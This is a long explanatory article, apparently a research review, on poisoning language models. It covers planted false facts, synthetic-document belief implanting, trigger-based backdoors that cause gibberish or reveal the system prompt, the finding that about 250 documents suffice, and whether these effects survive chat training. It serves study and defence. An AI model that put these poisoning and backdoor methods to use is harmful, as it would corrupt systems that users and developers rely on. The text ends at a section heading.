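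Some answers had already changed by step 100. The team showed the models their own false answers and asked for an explanation. A model that had given helium's atomic number as 4 wrote that helium has four protons in its nucleus. Another wrote that the Lusitania, rather than the Titanic, sank on its maiden voyage in 1912, and added that the disaster killed more than 1,500 people. The planted passages did not need to contain these explanations, because the models could fit the false answers into sentences they were already able to write.

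Later in training, many explanations broke down. One model still gave Marseille as the capital of France, but instead of an explanation it produced a request for restaurant tips, as if from someone planning a weekend there. Another repeated "5 × 6 = 25" many times. Churina and colleagues describe two stages, with coherent explanations up to about step 300 and breakdown after step 1,000. However, two of their five examples of breakdown come from step 300, the same step as the helium explanation.

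The researchers suggest that the breakdown may have occurred because they trained chat models on thousands of forum posts and news items, which can weaken the models' tendency to answer questions. The falsehood of the text may have had little to do with it. To separate the two causes, they would need to request the same explanations from a model trained only on true passages in the same styles.

### Where in the network it changes

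A language model passes text through a stack of layers (36 in the 3B model), each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the prompt's final token into logits, which are scores for each possible next token. A technique called the logit lens applies this conversion to earlier layers too, as if the model had stopped there. Churina and colleagues used it to track how strongly the model favored the correct and false answers from layer to layer.

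On the cheetah question, an early copy of the model ended with a logit difference of +4.5 in favour of the cheetah. A heavily poisoned copy also favoured the cheetah through layer 24, but its logit difference fell steeply from layer 26, crossed zero around layer 28 and ended at −11.5, 16 below the early copy. The paper also reports an average swing of about 16 across all 52 questions, but the averages it gives, +0.5 and −7.3, differ by about 8.

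At ratios of 50% or more, the average change was concentrated in the late layers, from about layer 25 on. This varied by question, and when the false answer was okapi and the correct one was zebra, the preference changed as early as layer 9. Churina and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a failure to maintain correct knowledge that the earlier layers still contain.

The logit lens only weakly supports that interpretation. In the cheetah example, the difference at layer 0 is +18, but this can't reflect any knowledge of animals because the list for the final token doesn't yet contain information from the rest of the question. In the middle layers, the average difference is close to zero even in the early copy of the model, so there is no clear correct answer for poisoning to overturn. The late layers may simply be where a preference for either answer first becomes visible.

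A second technique, activation patching, tests the effect of changing a layer. The researchers ran a question through the poisoned model, stopped at one layer, replaced the final token's activations with those from the same layer of a clean copy, and let the remaining layers continue. They counted the patch as successful if the log-likelihood difference rose from below zero to zero or above. Patching succeeded on up to 56.8% of the false answers. The best results came from layers near the top of both models, 29 to 36 in the 3B model and 19 to 24 in the 0.5B model.

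Patches near the top should work well, because few layers remain to alter the clean model's numbers before they become an answer. The more informative result is that patches helped less when the model preferred the falsehood more strongly. The team also switched off individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In the 3B model, a small number of late heads had a large effect on the preference, while in the 0.5B model some influential heads were as early as layer 1. The location of the influential heads therefore depends on the model, so a developer could not fix every poisoned fact by changing the same few layers.

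### A much smaller dose and unchanged test scores

In a *Nature Medicine* experiment published in January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues studied false text in a proportion closer to that of a real attack. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where Oermann works as a neurosurgeon, the team simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used open collection of training data. They had a language model write medical misinformation and replaced part of the collection with it. TechSpot reported that the targeted topics included general medicine and neurosurgery.

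Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the study's main result, that harmful content increased by 4.8 percent after the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false text about vaccines. The increase could be relative or in percentage points. If 10% of the answers had been harmful before, a relative increase would bring the figure to 10.5%, and an increase in percentage points would bring it to 14.8%. The team generated the false text, 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, for $5.

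A poison rate of 0.001% can still mean a high poison ratio for a narrow claim, because most of the 100 billion tokens have nothing to do with vaccines. We can't tell from the rate alone how high the ratio was.

The experiment also measured harmful medical answers in general, rather than answers about a single fact. A model could give more of them without a false claim replacing any particular correct answer in most of its replies. The result is good evidence that a small amount of concentrated misinformation can affect a model, but it doesn't show that 2,000 articles are enough to make a chatbot consistently deny a well-known medical fact.

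NYU Langone reports that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoning. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so poisoning may not change a model's score if few of them concern the planted claims. Oermann's team therefore developed a screen that checks a model's statements against a database of medical relationships.

A falling score can be as misleading as a stable one. Churina and colleagues tested their models on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short scene, and attributed a severe loss of common sense to the poison. Their poisoned 3B models dropped from 0.529 to between 0.367 and 0.408, a loss of 0.12 to 0.16. But a 3B model given the same amount of further training on unpoisoned text lost 0.15 to 0.17 by its later stages. The poisoned 7B models lost more, 0.21 to 0.27, but the unpoisoned comparison covered only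 the 3B size.

Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on false capitals and another on true ones, with the same number of sentences in the same order. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions in many subjects, the copy trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points below the original model but only 0.31 points below the other copy, well within the margin of error. In a second pair, which concerned a fact about the spleen, the copy trained on the false version lost 8.0 points, only 0.2 more than the copy trained on the true one. Nearly all the loss came from further training on a narrow set of sentences, whether true or false.

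### Acting on a planted claim

A model may repeat that Marseille is the capital of France without using the claim for anything else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined how far a planted claim spreads into a model's other answers and how well it survives criticism, which the paper calls belief depth. The paper uses "belief" to mean behaviour and internal patterns that resemble those for facts the model learned in ordinary training, whether or not the model has a mind.

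Researchers in AI safety would like to control what a model treats as true, and they need to know whether an edit really works. The method, synthetic document fine-tuning, builds on an earlier version by Rowan Wang of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Although the study was not meant to attack anyone, its method is close to what a well-organised poisoner would do.

The process begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model proposes types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then comes up with ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model, on 40,000 such documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, usually with one false claim at a time. Half the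 training documents supported the claim, and hardly any contradicted it.

The researchers compared this method with two others. In one, they gave the model the best of 20 persuasive prompts. In the other, an editing program changed selected parameters directly. The 24 false claims ranged from recent events that the model could not have read about to statements that contradict basic science. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded answers that did not clearly fit either.

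One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The team asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. After document training, the model usually applied the false temperature in tasks like these, even though the requests looked nothing like the training documents. A false law of gravity even changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A persuasive prompt also spread the claim to related questions, but direct editing mostly did not.

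The researchers told the models that their recent training had included something false and instructed them to reason from first principles. This greatly reduced support for false claims given in a prompt but only slightly reduced support for those learned from training documents. In a four-turn debate, a second model pointed out contradictions, but the document-trained models usually kept their position and often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the false background story.

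Longer reasoning didn't help much either. In a test on Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking made almost no difference to its answers on six planted claims. The output sometimes included the usual advice of 350°F for cakes but ended with 450°F anyway. The model rarely reversed its initial conclusion.

The planted claims were most durable when they concerned believable events, such as a golfer's refusal to join a rival tour, or technical details, such as an invented explanation of how Roman concrete repairs itself. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

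The models' internal numbers showed a similar division. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using these numbers. Ordinary probes classified most of the planted claims as true. A stricter set, trained on a mixture of planted and genuine facts, could still pick out most of the planted ones, but missed all the claims about events after the model's original training ended and three of the five about earlier events. This doesn't prove that a model represents the planted claims as false, since the probes may be detecting some quirk of machine-written documents.

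Churina and colleagues changed familiar facts easily, which seems to conflict with this result, but their main test only measured which of two answers the model preferred. Slocum and colleagues also argued with the model, and a model can abandon a claim under argument even if it prefers that claim in a two-answer test.

### Short statements and full documents

Tian and Rizoiu found a large gap between repeating a claim and acting on it. They trained eight models, from 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 short statements for each country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

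The researchers then used the models' knowledge in a game. The board shows eight city cards, including the true and the false capital. A simple program asks seven yes-or-no questions, each naming four of the cities and asking whether the country's capital is among them. The program uses the seven answers to pick one card, and it can still find the right card if one answer is wrong. The model never sees the whole board, and the training text contains nothing about the game.

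Although direct answers changed almost completely, the program picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games. After matching training on true capitals, it did so in 0.3% to 6.9%, so the false statements added 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The smallest model changed the most. The game can correct one error, which hides only some of the damage. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training.

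False training also produced mistakes that no document had taught. Gemma-2-9B chose the correct card in 88.1% of games after truthful training and in 61.7% after false training. The false capital accounted for only 10.3 of the 26.4 percentage points lost. When some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the combination can point to a third city, and an observer would have no reason to connect that error with a planted claim.

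The cake claim spread much further than the false capitals did. The experiments differ in model size, tasks and claims, so no single cause explains the contrast, but the training text is probably part of it. Slocum and colleagues compared their varied documents with simple paraphrases of the background story and found that variety was a main reason for the broader effect. A model trained on a thousand near-identical sentences learns how to complete that sentence, while one trained on recipes, news stories and oven manuals that all assume the same temperature also learns how to use the claim.

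Among tainted documents on the web, spam that repeats one slogan may do little more than produce a false answer to a direct question. But a myth backed by decades of articles, anecdotes and supposed explanations already has the variety that Slocum and colleagues had to create.

### Text that carries a warning

Much of the false text on the web comes with a sign that it is false. A fact-check quotes the rumour it rejects, and a satirical site may have a disclaimer at the bottom of the page. A person who reads the disclaimer can disregard the article. In pretraining, the disclaimer is just more text, and the model is still penalized less when it predicts the false sentences around it.

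A warning can help if the model learns to associate the claim with it, so that the false answer becomes likely only after similar words. Training can create such associations. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model on documents that each followed a prompt stating the relevant false fact. The prompt became more effective than it was with the original model, but the model still gave up the false claim when someone challenged it over several turns. It was less resistant than models that had learned a claim from synthetic documents alone, though those models were trained on 10,000 documents about their claim instead of a few hundred.

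A model can also use a false claim outside the context it learned to associate with that claim. Slocum and colleagues put the same marker at the start of every synthetic document, partly to stop the model from bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations. The models still used the claim in relevant answers when the marker was absent. The marker did not indicate that the documents were false, but an appendix to the paper covers documents with disclaimers. The disclaimers weakened belief only in egregious claims, those that contradicted basic knowledge, and did little to stop the model from learning believable falsehoods.

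Unlike adding a warning, correcting the text replaces the words that the model learns to predict. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people and charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires, but the posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson.

The researchers trained three models on the false posts, three on corrected versions and three on neutral text. They inserted 100 short passages into about 256,000 tokens, which made the posts 1.76% of the training text. The models trained on the false posts asserted that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for neutral text. With so few answers, the difference between 3 and 1 may be chance. The three models trained on false posts also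 varied widely, from 2 to 8 assertions in 12 answers.

Many real corrections fall between these cases. Articles that explain "vegetative electron microscopy" repeat the phrase to say that it is meaningless, so a model that learns from them is trained on the error and the correction together. The r − p formula suggests that the wording matters, because an article that repeats a rumour ten times and denies it once gives the training algorithm many more chances to learn the rumour than the denial.

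## What survives chat training, and how many documents it takes

In the experiments with false capitals and cake temperatures, researchers trained existing models on false text and tested them immediately afterwards. A chatbot is usually trained on a false web page during pretraining, among billions of other tokens, and then goes through SFT and often DPO before anyone uses it. These later stages could weaken or erase what the model learned from the page.

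### Planted conversations in models trained from scratch

Zhang and colleagues ran the first direct test. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted documents, scattered at random, made up 0.1% of the total. They then turned the models into chatbots with SFT and DPO, using conversations that contained no planted text.

Every planted document imitated a chat between a user and an assistant. The documents used the layouts of five existing chat models, but the team used a different layout for its own chat training, because a real attacker would not know which layout the developer had chosen.

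One of the attacks needed no trigger. The team picked 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs for factual comparisons, such as the heights of Mont Blanc and Mount Everest. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with two replies, one favouring each side. The planted conversations used 40 of the questions and always gave the reply that favoured the chosen side, which was the wrong answer for the factual pairs. The team tested the finished chatbot on the other ten questions. The attack succeeded on a question if the chatbot gave the reply favouring the chosen side a higher probability than the alternative.

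The poisoned chatbots favoured the planted side more often than clean ones did, for both products and facts. The paper charts the increases on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points, so most preferences stayed the same. The measure also compares only two prepared replies, and the chatbot may write something different by itself. In one of the generated replies the paper prints, a poisoned 7B model was asked whether Texas is larger than California. It answered that Texas is slightly smaller, at 121,500 square miles to California's 126,500. The real areas are about 269,000 for Texas and 164,000 for California.

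The other three attacks, including the gibberish backdoor, used a trigger. The researchers counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token, which a separate model, Llama 3 8B, calculated. A perplexity of 100 means that Llama 3 8B gave a typical token a probability of 1%.

By this measure, the backdoor survived both SFT and DPO. Without the trigger, the poisoned chatbots wrote as fluently as clean ones and did about as well on eight standard benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues repeated the pretraining with less poison. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the attack was still clearly effective at 0.001%, which is a million planted tokens. They tried these lower rates only for gibberish, so their evidence on planted beliefs comes only from the 0.1% rate.

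A third attack taught models to repeat their whole prompt, including any private instructions, when the trigger appeared. Poisoned models revealed more of their prompts than clean models did in response to a carefully worded request, except at the smallest size.

The fourth attack, which was meant to make models obey harmful requests, failed. In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that safety training had overwritten this backdoor. The version published in 2025 corrects this, reporting that the models had not reliably learned the behaviour even before safety training and that the trigger mostly made their replies incoherent. Researchers need to test for a backdoor before chat training to tell whether chat training removed it or the model never learned it.

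The paper argues that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of the training data. The team took Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could control 6.5% of Wikipedia and multiplied it by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the original OLMo training data, which gives roughly 0.27%. Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 is much smaller, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%. That would be enough for the gibberish attack but is far below the rate the team used to test beliefs.

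### A product preference before and after SFT

Graf and colleagues measured planted preferences before and after chat training. They reused three of Zhang and colleagues' product pairs (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and trained a separate set of models for each pair. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 40 tokens of web text per parameter.

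For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 questions with replies that favoured one company, planted 40 of them and kept 20 for testing. They compared each test reply with a copy with the two names swapped, so a model with no preference should score about 50%. Chat training was SFT on clean conversations. The table shows how much higher models poisoned at a rate of 0.1% scored than clean models of the same size.

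| Parameters | Increase before SFT (points) | Increase after SFT (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the planted text had about the same effect on models of every size. Afterwards, the smallest model kept two-fifths of that effect and the two largest kept less than 15%.

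Planting more text barely increased the effect that remained after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the 1.3B model, a poison rate of 0.001% raised the score by 11.2 points before SFT and 2.3 points after. A rate a hundred times higher raised it by 19.0 points before SFT and 2.6 points after.

The team also varied the layout of the planted text. Some passages labelled the speakers as user and assistant, some labelled them Q and A, and some had no labels. Before SFT, all three layouts raised the scores by 17 to 21 points. After SFT, the 1.3B model kept 2.6 points of that gain with the user and assistant labels, 2.2 with Q and A, and nothing measurable with unlabelled text.

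When Graf and colleagues tested using a language model to rewrite web pages, only about half of the documents that kept the planted claim also kept its question-and-answer layout. Developers who rewrite pages this way would therefore turn many planted comments into the kind of text that had the least effect on the larger chatbots.

### Why the two experiments differ

Zhang and colleagues found a consistent bias in chatbots with up to 7 billion parameters, while Graf and colleagues found almost none at 1.3 billion. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two ranges overlap, and if the decline in the table continued, a 7B model would retain even less.

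The amount of planted text doesn't explain it either. At a rate of 0.1%, Graf and colleagues' 1.3B models were each trained on about 52 million planted tokens about a single pair of companies. Zhang and colleagues planted 100 million tokens across 100 pairs, or about a million per pair if the shares were equal. Graf and colleagues' models had far more planted text per pair but ended up with less bias.

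The layout of the planted text may have played a part. Zhang and colleagues copied the layouts of real chat models, so their documents may have been closer to the conversations the finished chatbots had. Graf and colleagues' main results came from planted text that also imitated a chat, but only with plain labels for the two speakers. Their results for the other layouts are slight evidence that labels help a preference last, but at the largest size the difference is only about three points.

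The chat-training data may have mattered more. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF, two older public collections, while Graf and colleagues used the chat and safety portions of Dolci, a recent collection developed for OLMo. Better conversations might teach a model to compare products more evenly. Neither team tested this by training the same poisoned model on both collections. Zhang and colleagues also applied DPO, an extra stage that could have removed more of the bias.

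Zhang and colleagues also used a larger test, with 1,000 questions about 100 pairs, while Graf and colleagues used 60 questions about three pairs. On 60 questions, an increase of 2.6 points is fewer than two answers, which could easily be chance. The drop from 19.0 to 2.6 points is more convincing because it is about ten answers and every model size showed a large drop.

SFT can remove most of a planted preference, as He and colleagues expected when they argued that later training dilutes poison, but a developer can't assume that it will. Graf and colleagues' result is weak evidence about false facts, because all three of their pairs are commercial rivals, and the question of which is better often has no correct answer for SFT to restore.

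### Longer chat training and model size

Some commercial models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Developers use it heavily for agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands or using other software. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would last through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

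At a poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived chat training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the attack became more successful as the models got larger. Without the trigger, the planted output appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. Planted documents based on declarations produced a backdoor that lasted through all the training stages, while those based on demonstrations produced a much weaker one.

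*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that SFT cut a planted agent behaviour from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that reinforcement learning did not consistently reduce it further. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, DPO on clean data completely deactivated a backdoor planted during SFT to make models comply with harmful requests. The DPO data rewarded harmless replies, so it trained the models directly against the planted behaviour.

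Chat training may be best at removing the effects of poisoned documents when its examples cover the same kind of request as the poison. Ordinary chat data include many questions about products and many refusals of harmful requests, but they almost never contain an attacker's trigger. This would explain why product preferences faded in Graf and colleagues' models while triggered gibberish lasted in Zhang and colleagues' models. But this explanation is inferred from separate experiments, and it doesn't account for the product preferences that also lasted in Zhang and colleagues' models.

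The effect of model size also varies with the attack. Larger models retained a product preference less strongly in one study, but retained an agent backdoor more strongly in another. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that reveals prompts, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. They warn that their models may have been undertrained, since they used only about 5% of the full OLMo training run.

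### 250 documents at every size

If an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models should be safer, because they are usually trained on more text. A rate of 0.001% is 1 million tokens in a collection of 100 billion, but 100 million in a collection of 10 trillion. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the percentage or the absolute amount of tainted text mattered, because they trained all their models on the same quantity of text.

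Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

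The planted documents taught the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had used. Each began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

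The table shows the results for 250 documents. The increases are approximate and come from charts published by Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Planted share | Perplexity increase late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
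| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The 13B model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600M model, but 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work on both. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison. With 500 documents, the differences between sizes almost disappeared, and with 100, the attack failed at every size.

The backdoors appeared suddenly. With 250 planted documents, the increase in perplexity stayed close to zero for nearly half of the training run or longer. It then rose steeply in the 7B and 13B models after they had seen about 100 to 125 of those documents, and in the 600M model after roughly 150 to 250.

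The planted documents in the newer study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens and 100 contain 168,000. In Zhang and colleagues' older study, a million planted tokens clearly worked and 100,000 did not. Both results are consistent with a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens, although the two teams wrote their gibberish documents differently.

It isn't clear whether the number of poisoned documents or the number of tokens in them matters, because Souly and colleagues did not test different document lengths. Graf and colleagues used 250 documents as the target when they estimated how many web pages an attacker would have to try, but their planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the total number of tokens matters, an attacker would need more than 8,000 such comments to plant as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained.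 Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it bigger.

### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues tested whether the result depended on gibberish by trying a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They continued pretraining a partly trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on mixtures that were between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Again, the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model was trained on, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

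The arrangement of the documents did matter. A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. When the researchers packed more planted documents into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that it has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. In one test they used batches of 1,024 documents, all planted, and the attack became strong after four batches, or about 4,100 documents. Text that an outsider plants on the web would probably be scattered across batches, which takes fewer documents.

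Souly and colleagues also imagined an attacker who could reach the data for SFT. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, a few of which taught it to switch to German after a trigger. At every size, between 50 and 90 planted examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the number of planted ones. The term 0.9^β shrinks towards zero as β grows, so the success rate approaches 100%. According to the formula, an attacker facing 100 times as much data needs only about a sixth more planted examples to reach a success rate of 80%. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data points.

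Training settings had a much larger effect than the amount of data. The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. When the team lowered it to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of planted examples needed rose from 20 to 90. A developer's choice of settings could therefore change the number needed several times over, so the figure of 250 does not apply to all training runs.

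The figure of 250 documents also applies to base models, before any chat training. Souly and colleagues did not assess how likely a backdoor is to survive realistic chat training, but they found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. In an appendix, they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test favours the defender, because its examples directly oppose the planted behaviour, which a real developer wouldn't know.

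The best evidence that the effects of a small amount of tainted text can survive chat training is still Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack, which used a million tokens. These experiments don't show whether the number of documents needed stays the same in models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic adds that the number may not stay the same for more complex behaviours, such as writing faulty code, which earlier work found harder to plant.

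### From a trigger to a false fact

The 250-document result depends on a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains, so it does not mean that 250 pages could make a chatbot name Marseille as the capital of France. Nearly every passage in which a model encounters the trigger is one the attacker planted. The poison ratio for text that follows the trigger is therefore close to 100%, and adding clean text doesn't lower it. According to the r − p formula, training on these passages keeps raising the probability of gibberish after the trigger until it is nearly certain.

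A larger collection contains more pages that correctly name Paris as the capital of France, so a fixed number of false documents makes up a smaller share of the pages on that fact. Adding 250 false documents to 18 million honest ones that name the capital gives a poison ratio of about 0.0014%, while adding 250 to only ten honest documents about an obscure village gives a ratio of 96%. A fixed count may therefore be a reasonable guide for claims that almost nobody has written about, but for a well-known fact, the number of false documents needed should grow with the number of true ones.

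This is an inference from how training works. To test it directly, researchers would have to plant the same number of false documents in collections with different numbers of true ones. None of the experiments described here did that, but some provide indirect evidence.

The product preferences that Graf and colleagues planted seem to depend on the amount of planted text rather than its share of the training data, at least before SFT. Their 65M model with a planted share of 0.01% and their 709M model with a share of 0.001% were each trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 planted tokens. Their scores rose by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite the tenfold difference in share. With ten times as much planted text in each, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The inference predicts this for a question such as whether Boeing is better than Airbus, because the web contains opinions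 on both sides and no standard answer that most pages repeat.

Teaching a model a false fact appears to take more documents than teaching it a trigger, even when the same round of training includes little opposing text. When Slocum and colleagues varied the number of synthetic documents, their models usually began to adopt a false claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. That is 8 to 40 times as many documents as in the gibberish attack, but the test was also harder, because the models had to apply the claim in a range of tasks rather than just produce gibberish. Less plausible claims took more documents, perhaps because they conflict more with what the model learned in pretraining.

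Slocum and colleagues also kept the length of training fixed and reduced the number of different documents, so the model saw each one more often. This worked almost as well for the more plausible claims, but weakened the effect for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A document count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how varied the documents are and how strongly the model's earlier training contradicts them.

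Adding more documents can also make little difference beyond a certain point. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on documents asserting 40 false facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's rate of belief was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Even with 500, it didn't adopt the false claims most of the time. The study trained the model on documents alone, with no chat training afterwards, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain in a finished chatbot.

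## Why the same chatbot gives conflicting answers

A chatbot that has learned a falsehood may still sometimes answer correctly. Two people can get different answers because the software happened to pick different tokens, because they used different wording or languages or asked for different formats, or because the provider replaced the model between their questions. Unpoisoned models are also inconsistent, so a contradiction alone is not a sign of tainted documents.

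### Sampling between two learned answers

Suppose a model has learned one correct and one false answer to a question, each a single token, and gives nothing else a noticeable probability. The log-likelihood difference (ΔLL), which compares the log probabilities of the two answers, then determines how often the chatbot gives the correct one:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔLL/T))

Two replies disagree when one is correct and the other is false. This can happen in either order, so the probability of disagreement is 2 × P(correct) × P(false). With a difference of 0.4 and a temperature of T = 1, the correct answer has a probability of 0.60, as in the earlier example, so two replies disagree 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 48% of the time.

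The table adds four differences, for poison ratios of 10%, 50%, 90% and 100% from top to bottom. They are close to the averages that Churina and colleagues measured in their 3B model at the end of training.

| ΔLL | Correct answers at T = 1 | Replies disagree at T = 0.5 | Replies disagree at T = 1 | Replies disagree at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3.5 | 97% | 0.2% | 6% | 25% |
| +0.4 | 60% | 43% | 48% | 50% |
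| −1.5 | 18% | 9% | 30% | 44% |
| −4.5 | 1% | 0.02% | 2% | 17% |
| −7.3 | 0.07% | below 0.001% | 0.1% | 5% |

Partial poisoning can therefore make a chatbot give conflicting answers, while a thoroughly poisoned chatbot gives false answers consistently. At −7.3, only about one user in 1,500 would get the correct answer.

Lowering the temperature makes a chatbot give its most likely answer more often, whether or not that answer is true. At a difference of −1.5, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts disagreements from 30% to 9%, but it also raises the share of false answers from 82% to 95%. At a temperature of zero, only the sign of the difference matters, so a model at +0.4 always gives the correct answer and a model at −0.4 always gives the false one, even though the two models are almost equally uncertain.

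These calculations describe a single question, but the experiment's results varied widely between questions. At a ratio of 50%, the average difference of −1.5 would make 82% of the clear answers false if it applied to every question, but the actual share was between 36% and 51%. The differences for individual questions had a standard deviation of about 3 to 6. If they followed a bell curve around −1.5 with a standard deviation of 4, two replies to a randomly chosen question would disagree about 17% of the time, rather than the 30% calculated from the average alone. With an average of −7.3 and a standard deviation of 6, the replies would disagree about 6% of the time, rather than 0.1%. Even a heavily poisoned model can therefore give conflicting answers to the few questions where the false claim is not clearly more likely.

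### When training documents contradict each other

A model can learn conflicting answers to the same question because its training documents disagree. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that the model may then learn several answers with similar probabilities, or mainly the most frequent one. Documents can disagree even if each was accurate when it was written. For example, a page from 2015 and a page from 2025 may name different prime ministers.

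Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied what such a contradiction does inside a model. They wrote short biographies of fictional people, using invented names for universities and companies. One thousand people had two biographies each, which differed only in the person's university or employer, and another thousand had one each. The researchers continued pretraining four models, with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, on this collection. They also trained clean copies of the models on the same collection without the second biographies.

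They then asked each model to complete sentences about the people with two biographies, such as a sentence saying where a man named Niels Cavalli studies. At a temperature of zero, the models gave the second version for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people. The r − p formula would suggest this result, because half the documents contain each version. The two probabilities should therefore be close, and small accidents of training or wording decide which is higher. Because the temperature was zero, a user who repeated one of these prompts would get the same answer each time and see no sign of the conflict.

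Pham and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure the models' uncertainty at each layer as entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises when several tokens share it. In GPT-2 XL, entropy fell in both copies until about layer 40 of 48. In the clean copy it then kept falling towards zero, but in the other copy it rose towards 1, roughly the level two equally likely answers would produce. The other three models showed the same pattern. As in *Layer of Truth*, the conflict may begin earlier and only become visible in the late layers.

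The researchers could often switch an answer from the second version to the first by amplifying 30 attention heads that favoured the first. This worked in 84% to 99% of cases involving the fictional people, but only 48% to 78% of those involving real facts. Pham and colleagues suggest that different groups of heads retrieve the two versions, and that the model gives whichever version the prompt activates more strongly. If so, contradictory training data could cause a chatbot to change its answer when a user rewords the question.

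The real facts came from DynamicQA, a collection of facts sorted into those that never change, those that change over time and those that people dispute. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, describes using semantic entropy on this collection to measure conflict within a model. Pham and colleagues report that the original DynamicQA study found greater uncertainty about disputed facts than about settled ones.

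### Whether models learn to favour reliable sources

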